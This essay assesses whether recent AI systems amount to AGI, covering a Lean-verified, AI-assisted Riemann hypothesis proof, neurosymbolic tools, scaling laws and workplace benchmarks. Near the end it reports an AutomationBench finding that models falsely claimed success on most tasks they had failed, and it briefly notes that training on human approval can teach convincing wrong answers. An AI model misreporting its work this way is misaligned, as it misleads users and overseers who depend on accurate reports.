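A polynomial of degree 1,000 can vanish 20 times each at no more than 50 points. Requiring it to vanish more times at each point lowers that limit.

This doesn't carry over to ordinary whole numbers. We differentiate a polynomial to find out how many times it vanishes at a point, but it isn't clear what differentiating the number 7 would mean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the decisive idea was to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Alpöge credits this idea to Claude. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand.

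In the note he published with the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he found a simplified setting where two quite different ideas worked together, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He and Claude had been working together for months, but his timeline for this proof covers only 6 October to 16 November. Its first entry is a result that OpenAI had announced. The *Scientific American* article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) had reported on 12 August that Claude couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Just before the announcement, the prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035.

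### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as Lean code instead of publishing a paper. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and volunteers counted some 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline in Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

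The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had gone through it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
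3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly altered one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that people had written separately in different programming languages.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks on his university's servers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that a second checker examined all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, which concerns questions such as how evenly primes are split among the final digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

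On 22 November Marcus called the proof "hardly elegant" and repeated Alpöge's claim that an account of it in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Marcus couldn't have known that the number was a "joke", which Alpöge admitted only the following day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

Even the smaller figure soon turned out to be a poor guide to how long the proof had to be. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version that proves the same theorems. It cut the code by 99.6%, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* (2026). Another edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read. At 50 lines to a page, the compact version would fill about 1,500 pages. That's still long, but the mathematician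 Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft on the same problem without AI.

People don't yet understand the proof well. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end in the days after its release. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but the guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians want proofs they can understand and share, so that they can see for themselves why a theorem is true. A proof they can't follow therefore defeats much of the purpose. Mathematicians' disappointment is reasonable, but it gives little reason to think less of the system's abilities. If a student handed in a correct proof that was too hard for her professors, they might complain about her writing,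 but they'd hardly conclude that she was bad at mathematics.

### Needing a mathematician

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but wrote that current AI couldn't have done it alone. If AGI had arrived, he argued, "you wouldn't have needed the human mathematician to guide the whole process".

He's probably right that this proof needed an expert. Quanta Magazine agreed, and contrasted the proof in this respect with other recent AI results. But "the whole process" is an exaggeration. Alpöge chose the direction, but he admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, and he can't have guided Claude closely through steps he doesn't follow. We should discount his praise for Claude a little, since he works for Anthropic and its shares had started trading the day before. But he was giving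 away credit for the most famous proof in modern mathematics, which people rarely do lightly.

Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge's note describes some new ones, including the chain of theta lifts, and the Lean and Mathlib communities referred to the proof's "new ideas" the day before Marcus's post. It may take years to find out how useful these ideas are to other mathematicians.

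Even if Claude needed Alpöge at every step, that wouldn't show that Claude isn't AGI. No human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, with or without help, so if general intelligence required proving it alone, no human would be generally intelligent. Marcus's inference works only if AGI means something far beyond human ability, which neither his 2022 definition nor the one he signed in 2025 requires.

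We don't hold collaboration against people. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, which he closed the following year with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Nobody concluded that Wiles lacked general intelligence. Many doctoral students get both their problem and their first idea from a supervisor. If one of them then went further than the supervisor could follow, we'd think she was exceptional.

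Marcus could answer that people need help only sometimes, whereas an AI system always needs somebody to find a promising approach for it. That would be a real weakness. A researcher who could never find her own approach to a problem would lack an important ability, however fast she worked once somebody gave her one.

The October results count against "always". Torres reports that *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's 377 results, most of which took a single prompt. But the mathematician Sophie Huiberts counts 372 results, spread over 719 PDFs, and says in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that the collection contains errors serious enough for a retraction. Five weeks after the release, many of the results still hadn't gone through the full set of Lean checks. Even if a third of the results turned out to be wrong, that would leave about 250 open problems that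 a system solved without a mathematician guiding it step by step. It would help to know how many problems the system tried and failed to solve.

The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence because people still disagree about how much of it came from human mathematicians, as De Toffoli and Duede report in *After Math* (2026). The origin of the invariant subspace proof is clearer. According to the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers then confirmed it. A formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper is five pages long, so AI proofs can be short.

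Ten days after Marcus wrote that AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician, a model had solved a famous problem, apparently without one. It would be just as hasty to conclude from this that AGI has arrived. Marcus has a better argument against that conclusion that doesn't depend on whether a mathematician helped.

### What a proof checker does for a model

As Marcus had said when Astra came out, mathematics is a verifiable domain. He points out that Alpöge and Claude could use Lean, itself a symbolic tool, and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had written over several years. Such a library, which has no counterpart in medicine, is useful because a theorem has to be formalized only once. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that anyone can then build on that theorem, so work in Lean gets faster as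 the library grows.

A checker helps first in training. Developers give the model a problem, let it write many attempts, and run each one through the checker. They then adjust the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. A simple version of the rule is:

Δθ = η × (r − b) × ∇ log p

- θ stands for the model's weights, and Δθ is the change in them after one attempt.
- η is the learning rate, as in the formula for Marcus's copying network.
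- r is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't.
- b is the average of r over all the attempts at the same problem.
- p is the probability the model gave to that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction of change in the weights that would raise it fastest.

If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, b is 0.0625, so each success is reinforced by 0.9375 and each failure is discouraged by 0.0625. If all 64 fail, or all succeed, r − b is zero every time and the model learns nothing, so developers need a large supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on millions of problems in Lean, too many for people to mark. People can also be fooled by a confident wrong answer, so a model that trains on their approval may learn to give answers that sound right but aren't.

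The checker also helps when the model works on a new problem, because the model can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance that at least one is. Lean checks them all, so the mathematician doesn't have to read the failed ones.

Suppose there is no proof checker, only a reviewer who always recognizes a right answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Of the 5,000 attempts, about 5 are right and 4,995 are wrong. The reviewer accepts the 5 right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so about one in eleven accepted answers is correct. A 1% error rate would be excellent for a human reviewer, but it makes this kind of search nearly useless.

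Checking also keeps errors from compounding. If the original Riemann proof had needed all of its 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and Claude had got each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting them all right would have been about 1 in 10^356. With Lean, Claude could find each mistake and fix it before building on it. An unreliable model can therefore produce a correct proof, so these proofs reveal little about the reliability that Marcus considers essential to AGI.

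Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an impressive feat of brute force that didn't lead to much else. The comparison understates how general Claude is. Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude used specialized tools for the proof, but it is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about tax.

The mathematician Kit Yates prefers a comparison with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which astonished professional Go players. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will come to see the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. His comparison also fits better because DeepMind later adapted the learning method from its Go and chess programs for AlphaProof. The method did carry over from games to mathematics,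 but in both fields a computer can check the result.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction, though he finds it much more alarming than Marcus does. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Besides mathematics, that includes much of programming, engineering and AI research. A system that mastered all of it would change the world even if Marcus were right that it wasn't AGI.

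### Where nothing checks the answer

Marcus thinks AI's skill at mathematical proof won't carry over well to open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it is indirect.

Models can do mathematics without a proof checker such as Lean. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. Torres reports that within about eight hours of the release of Masullo's draft in November 2026, readers had used several AI models to find problems in it. Masullo said the draft was far from finished, so its problems may have been easy to find, but the models were evaluating an argument that Lean couldn't check.

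In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models to see whether gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other things. Copies that learned by trial and reward improved in other subjects too.

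This experiment is some of the best evidence against Marcus, because AI companies now rely heavily on training by reward. But many of the other tests, such as science questions and coding, also had answers that a computer could check. The experiment therefore shows that skill can spread among subjects with checkable answers, while Marcus's critics need to show that it also spreads to subjects without them.

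Mathematics includes work that no program can mark, such as explaining an argument clearly and crediting other people's ideas. The AI results have been much weaker here. Huiberts complains that OpenAI's papers don't attribute ideas properly, and Alpöge said he couldn't produce a readable version of his own proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found, in a paper that Torres summarizes, that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. Lean had checked the code, but that didn't guarantee that the explanation was right. Marcus would predict this pattern. Still, the companies were racing to publish, and we can't tell how well their models would explain a proof if that were the goal.

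Outside mathematics, AI performance depends heavily on the task. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases much better than physicians did, so strong performance isn't confined to fields with a proof checker. But those cases had known diagnoses to check the answers against. METR's staff had no answer key when they asked models to design new tests of AI, and they found none of the designs useful. In *Humanity's First Exam*, longer reasoning, which helps so much with proofs, did little for vision, even though the questions had definite answers. So a lack of checkable answers can't be the only limit on these systems.

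Some answers are also easier to check than others. Lean can reject a faulty lemma in moments, but a trial may take years to show whether a new drug works. Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis won't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Software can already check much of a tax return, but a badly drafted contract clause may do no harm until a dispute ten years later. If Marcus is right about verification, AI should become reliable at tax returns well before it becomes reliable at contracts.

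## Whether language models with symbolic tools vindicate Marcus

Claude and Alpöge used the proof checker Lean, and Astra kept notes on its games in its own shorthand. Both cases combined a neural network with explicit symbols, an approach called neurosymbolic AI that Marcus has recommended for decades. Marcus (2025) declared in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July, that the AI companies had proved him right by giving their models symbolic tools. When Astra came out, he called its symbolic world models "extraordinarily vindicating".

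Critics draw the opposite conclusion. In a discussion of *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* on the forum Hacker News, an anonymous commenter wrote that counting a model's use of Python as a win for Marcus "looks like a surrender". After all, the system that writes the Python is the kind of LLM whose limits Marcus had spent years describing.

Each side has a point, because Marcus has defended three different theses:

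1. Scaling up training alone will not produce AGI.
2. Reliable systems need symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and proof checkers.
3. The machinery for handling symbols has to be built into a system's architecture, because training won't produce it.

The evidence is fairly good for the thesis about scaling, mixed for the one about tools, and mostly against the one about architecture.

### Two ways to add symbols

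Marcus explained in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, that manipulating symbols requires patterns that stand for something and procedures that work on those patterns as algebra does, whatever they stand for. A spreadsheet that multiplies price by quantity does so correctly even for a price nobody has typed before.

A code interpreter gives an LLM procedures of this kind. Suppose a user asks what $2,350 will be worth after 17 years at 4.1% interest, compounded monthly:

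1. The model writes a short program containing the formula 2350 × (1 + 0.041/12)^(12 × 17).
2. The software around the model passes the program to an interpreter, which runs it by fixed rules.
3. The interpreter returns 4712.54, and the software adds this to the text the model is reading.
4. The model writes its answer. If the program crashed, the model reads the error message and tries again.

The interpreter does the arithmetic correctly, but it will also run a wrong formula. The network chooses the formula, and it learned to do this in training, without hand-written rules for turning questions about savings into Python.

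Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, works differently. Its engineers gave it a deduction engine with rules of geometry. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, for example, the engine applies its rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. A language model then suggests an extra point, such as the midpoint of the third side. The engine starts again, finds that the two halves of the triangle match, and concludes that the angles are equal. On a set of 30 olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 without the language model and 25 with it.

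AlphaGeometry's hand-designed symbolic engine controls what counts as proved, since a statement is accepted only once the engine derives it. When an LLM is given Python, the LLM controls whether the tool is used, what code it runs and what happens with the result.

Marcus's earlier texts mostly describe systems like AlphaGeometry. His main examples in 2022 were AlphaGo, in which programmers combined neural networks with tree search, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins using representations its designers carefully constructed. In his 2018 appraisal he called deep learning "one tool among many", which sounds more like an LLM that uses tools, but none of his main examples was a network that wrote the symbolic part itself. In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a specialized logic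 solver.

### Pure scaling

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how an LLM's loss, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text, changes with the computation used to train it. They found roughly this pattern:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The improvements were small but very regular, and many people in the industry saw them as a route to AGI. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

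In *Nautilus* that March, Marcus had objected that predicting words well isn't the same as understanding them, and that the pattern was only an observation, which might stop holding. He and Davis had asked GPT-3 to continue a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. It wrote, "drink it. You are now dead."

Marcus's timing was poor, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than GPT-3. But in February 2025, he pointed out in *Fortune* that xAI's Grok 3 had used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2 and still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Companies had also begun to train reasoning models by then, but Marcus treated longer reasoning as something new to try scaling, not as part of pure scaling.

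Marcus was right about de Freitas's slogan. The systems that people now call AGI have all had further training by trial and reward, and they reason at length and use tools, so none of them is simply a bigger GPT-3. But companies adopted these methods because they gave better results for the money, which doesn't show that a bigger text predictor could never have reached AGI. A pure text predictor that met a reasonable definition of AGI would refute Marcus, but no company has much reason to pay to try building one.

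The thesis is also narrower than it sounds. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, and training by trial and reward uses a lot of computation too, so scaling still works if it includes this kind of training.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus goes too far in the other direction. He writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. His evidence was a leaked file of 3,167 lines, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points. But nearly all software contains many if-then rules, including a chatbot's login code. We can't tell from the file's length how much it contributes to Claude Code's performance.

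A better test is to keep the surrounding code the same and change the model. mini-SWE-agent is a coding agent of about 100 lines that gives a model little more than a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it solved about 22% with GPT-4o and about 74% with the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. Models had seen some of these problems in training, so the gain is probably exaggerated. Still, the gain can't come from the hand-written code, which was essentially the same for both models. Marcus could fairly add that a command line is a symbolic tool, and that neither model could have run its fixes without one.

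### Taking the tools away

Researchers can measure how much a tool contributes by removing it. Luyu Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon did this in 2022 with Program-Aided Language models, which Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes as an example of neurosymbolic AI. They had OpenAI's model Codex solve school word problems either by reasoning in words or by writing a Python program, then replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones. In July 2025 xAI published scores for Grok 4 with and without tools, which Marcus called "one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen".

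| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | School word problems | 66% | 72% |
| Codex | The same problems with much larger numbers | 23% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | AIME, a mathematics competition for schools | 92% | 99% |
| Grok 4 | Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 25% | 39% |

The results for larger numbers are what Marcus would expect. The method for solving a problem doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, but Codex without Python did far worse when they were large. In another test, Gao and colleagues asked Codex to work out the output of its own programs without running them. Its score on the ordinary problems fell from 72% to 23% because it often couldn't carry out a procedure it had written correctly.

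How much tools helped Grok 4 depended on the test. Python removed about six-sevenths of its errors on the AIME, where many problems reduce to a calculation. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects that people take this competition by hand, so comparing their scores with Grok 4's score using Python isn't fair. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools removed less than a fifth of the errors. Those tools also included web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking things up rather than manipulating symbols.

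Results like these do vindicate Marcus against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2018, Hinton compared building hybrid systems to putting electricity into a petrol engine, and said that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". By 2025, the leading companies were all including programs in their systems.

But Belle and Marcus claim that a logical solver distinct from the LLM is "unavoidable", not merely useful. The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a rough test of this claim. In July 2024, AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and AlphaGeometry's successor together solved four of the six problems, though some took days. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), Marcus presented them as the way forward. In 2025, language models solved five of that year's six problems within the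 contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language without Lean.

The problems were different each year, and symbolic programs may have produced some of the language models' training data, a practice Marcus suspects is common. But the models used no separate solver during the contest. The models that took *Humanity's First Exam* also had no tools, and the best of them made few mistakes.

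Marcus's strongest cases are long, exact procedures like the Tower of Hanoi, where models working without code broke down at about eight disks. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 experiment at Tufts University in which Timothy Duggan and colleagues had robots solve a version of the puzzle. With three blocks, a hybrid system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used far less energy.

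The hybrid is the right choice for getting a robot to stack blocks. But Marcus acknowledges that it was built for this task, and says he would like a general system that can work out what each situation requires. The experiment can't show whether such a system would need a hand-designed planner.

If a model could solve a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle as reliably without code as with it, that would be strong evidence against the thesis about tools. Most people would also fail that test. An accountant would make mistakes if she had to do a company's books in her head, and we don't consider her less intelligent for using a spreadsheet.

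For the same reason, the thesis does little to show that AGI hasn't arrived. Astra and its rivals already have symbolic tools, so a lack of such tools can't be what keeps them from being AGI. Marcus replies that the tools are necessary but not sufficient, and that AGI will need "far more integration than a mere bolt-on would provide". He may be right, but he then has to say what else AGI requires and show that present systems lack it.

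### Built in or learned

In 1998, Marcus pointed to neural networks that couldn't copy odd numbers and argued that the ability to apply rules to new cases has to be built in. He sees code interpreters as an example of this built-in ability, and wrote in July 2025 that AI companies "are innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it".

This is only partly right. Engineers supply the interpreter, but the model has to learn when to use it, how to express a problem as a program and what to do when the program fails.

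The opposing view owes much to Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same sequence again and again:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress levels off.
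4. Somebody else overtakes them with a general method that makes better use of growing computing power.

Chess programmers tried to encode what grandmasters know, but a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should give a system only general methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made. He names search and learning as two kinds of method that scale.

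On this reading, an LLM that writes Python is another case of the bitter lesson. The interpreter contains no knowledge of savings accounts or triangles. The model learned how to represent them in symbols from enormous amounts of data and computation, while decades of work on hand-written rules had produced nothing nearly as general. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a 2022 reply to Marcus in Noema by Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, reports that many deep learning researchers already disagreed with Marcus about whether networks could reason with symbols. If symbolic skill comes from training, as these researchers expected, then Marcus was right that the skill mattered but mistaken about its source.

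Both sides claim AlphaGo. Marcus counts it as a hybrid because it used tree search, while Sutton counts Go as a victory for search and learning. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games but kept the search. DeepMind also rated its network playing alone, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The network's rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full system. If d is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score is:

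E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A difference of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. So the best play required search, as Marcus says, but didn't require training on human games, as Sutton would expect.

Hand-built structure still has advantages, especially where data is scarce. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of objects with 99% accuracy. Her system, which uses a network to recognize objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, gets 92% right with 1% of those examples. Sutton could accept this, since he agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. But he told the same reporter that "adding a symbolic,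 more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

### Sutton and Chollet on language models

Sutton doesn't side with the LLM companies, however. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs learn to mimic people who understand the world, which isn't the same as understanding it. He thinks that intelligence requires a goal and that a system should learn from the consequences of its actions. He also said that LLMs "will not be surprised by what happens next", meaning they don't change when a prediction fails.

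In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He said they made excellent use of computation but depend on text that people wrote, which will run out. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning.

Sutton and Marcus therefore agree that LLMs aren't enough, but for nearly opposite reasons. Sutton thinks they rely too much on human knowledge, and Marcus thinks they have too little built-in structure. If Sutton's agents succeeded, they would count against Marcus's thesis about architecture at least as much as LLMs do.

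Part of Sutton's criticism no longer applies to Astra. In ARC Prize's trial with code, Astra checked its own predictions, so in that sense an unexpected result could change what it did next. Sutton's main complaint still applies, because the network's weights stay the same while it is in use, and Astra had to start again in its next game.

François Chollet's position lies between theirs. In 2024 he wrote that an LLM with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, which Marcus quotes with approval. The same year he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, partly because LLMs had drawn attention away from other research. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark about OpenAI that October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it predates the reasoning models and may no longer be Chollet's view.

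Chollet holds that intelligence means putting together new programs for new problems, with neural networks guiding the search for them. In January 2025 he announced a company, Ndea, to work on this. When o3 did well on his first benchmark, he guessed that it was searching through possible chains of reasoning, much like searching through programs. Nat McAleese, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said that its predecessor, o1, was just an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from doing more of it. If McAleese is right, o3 learned whatever searching it did without anyone having to build it in.

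### Whose idea Astra vindicates

Marcus recommended joining neural networks to classical AI, but he told Hoffmann that this wouldn't be enough to produce systems that can "observe something and build a structured set of representations" of how it works. In July 2025 he still listed this ability among the things AI lacked. Fourteen months later Astra did something very like this in games it had never seen, so Marcus deserves credit for saying early that the ability mattered.

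How Astra does this is a harder problem for Marcus. It scored its 99.9% without a code interpreter, which ARC Prize allowed only in a separate trial, so the network itself both wrote the symbols and applied them. Marcus distinguished in 2022 between having symbols and processing them, and by that distinction the shorthand shows only that Astra has them. But Astra could hardly have won so many levels in so few moves without also processing them correctly most of the time.

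Mao, whose own systems use hand-designed symbolic parts, told Scientific American that she hoped for systems that "also invent their own symbolic representation". Astra's shorthand is a modest example. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it came from training rather than hand design.

OpenAI could largely settle the matter by disclosing how Astra works. A symbolic component inside the model would support Marcus's thesis about architecture. If Astra is an ordinary transformer with a lot of training, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, unless Marcus counts the transformer itself as machinery for symbols. He would need to say whether he does before OpenAI discloses the design, because otherwise he could fit the thesis to either answer and the disclosure would not test it.

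## How much human work current systems can do

If companies could hire a mind as capable as a well-educated adult for a few dollars an hour, we'd expect them to hire many. Most people still have their jobs, so perhaps no such mind is available. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, make a similar argument in their reply to the *Nature* essay. They cite evidence that only a minority of companies get meaningful returns from AI, which they call "difficult to reconcile with claims of general intelligence".

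Nils Nilsson's employment test, which is on the AGI Society's list, is based on a similar idea, but Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines *could* do acceptably. Economic statistics measure only what machines already do, which may be much less.

### Exposure, productivity and returns

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, and cite two studies from 2023. In one, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues took tasks from a US government database of occupations and had people and GPT-4 judge whether an LLM could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. They estimated that an LLM alone could do this for about 15% of all tasks, and an LLM with extra software built around it could do it for about half.

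That study didn't test a model on the tasks, so it doesn't measure reliability. A tool can also halve the time a job takes without being able to do the job alone. In the other study, Edward Felten and colleagues rated how closely language modelling relates to human abilities such as understanding speech, then ranked occupations by how much they depend on those abilities, with telemarketers at the top. A ranking can show that telemarketers are more exposed than roofers, but not how much of either job AI can do.

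For the whole economy, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The estimate comes from a short multiplication:

G = e × a × s = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

- G is the gain in productivity over ten years.
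- e is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, which Acemoglu derived from Eloundou's study.
- a is the share of those tasks that companies would find it profitable to automate within ten years. It comes from a study of computer vision, not language models.
- s is the average saving in cost on each automated task. Acemoglu based it on experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants.

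Acemoglu's 0.66% figure is a forecast that takes AI's ability as an input. If AI could affect half of all tasks, companies automated four-fifths of those, and the saving was 30%, the same formula would give 12%. Citing the 0.66% as evidence that AI has limited abilities is circular, because Acemoglu got a small number partly by assuming limited abilities.

The evidence about companies comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at MIT, which became famous for finding that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. The sample was small and not random. They also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbots for their jobs, though only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription, so the researchers may have missed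 some of the benefit.

Still, the NANDA report partly supports Marcus, at least for the products of 2025. It attributes many of the failures to tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to how a company worked, which are weaknesses in the product, not just in the customer.

Newer statistics also show fairly modest change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found no evidence of AI-driven transformation in seven of its 12 aggregate indicators as of May. In an S&P Global survey, the share of companies where AI had reduced headcount over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share where it had increased headcount. These figures are evidence against the claim that AI had already taken over most work by then. They don't reflect what Astra can do, because OpenAI released it later, in September.

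### Giving AI the whole task

We can learn more about an AI agent's ability by giving it a complete piece of work and checking the result. Regulators and reluctant managers don't affect the result, so a failure is harder to blame on slow adoption.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The agent gets the input files and a computer with the relevant software. It might have to lay out a circuit board or work out legal fees from a billing register. In most cases a script then compares the result with the expert's. Some mistakes bring the score to zero however good the rest of the work is, as when a plan for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something.

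OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% but doesn't specify what the number measures. It probably includes partial credit, because the same table lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%, while Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5 fully completed only 22% of the tasks. On a newer version of the test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Astra as fully completing 42.6% of 122 tasks, with an average score of 73.1% when partly finished work counts. The full-completion rate is usually more important to an employer, because somebody still has to find what is wrong or missing in partly finished work.

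Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote quick scripts instead of using the software a professional would use.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests office work that involves several applications at once. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary for the team. The agent gets no partial credit. A program checks that every record is correct at the end and that the agent hasn't done anything extra, such as emailing the whole company.

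Astra's score of 41.4% doesn't measure the share of office work it can do, because Shepard and Salimans added misleading records and overlapping rules to tasks that models completed too easily. They also report no human score for comparison. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even Anthropic's small model Haiku scored 97%.

Their most worrying result is that models often report success on tasks they have failed. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 72% of the tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. An assistant who says she couldn't find a client's file is much less trouble than one who falsely says she has updated it. Astra fails less often than those models, but we'd need to know how often it reports success when it fails.

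*OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 108 long computer workflows. About 70% of them take a skilled person more than an hour, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Graders check about 27 points per task, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score and covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

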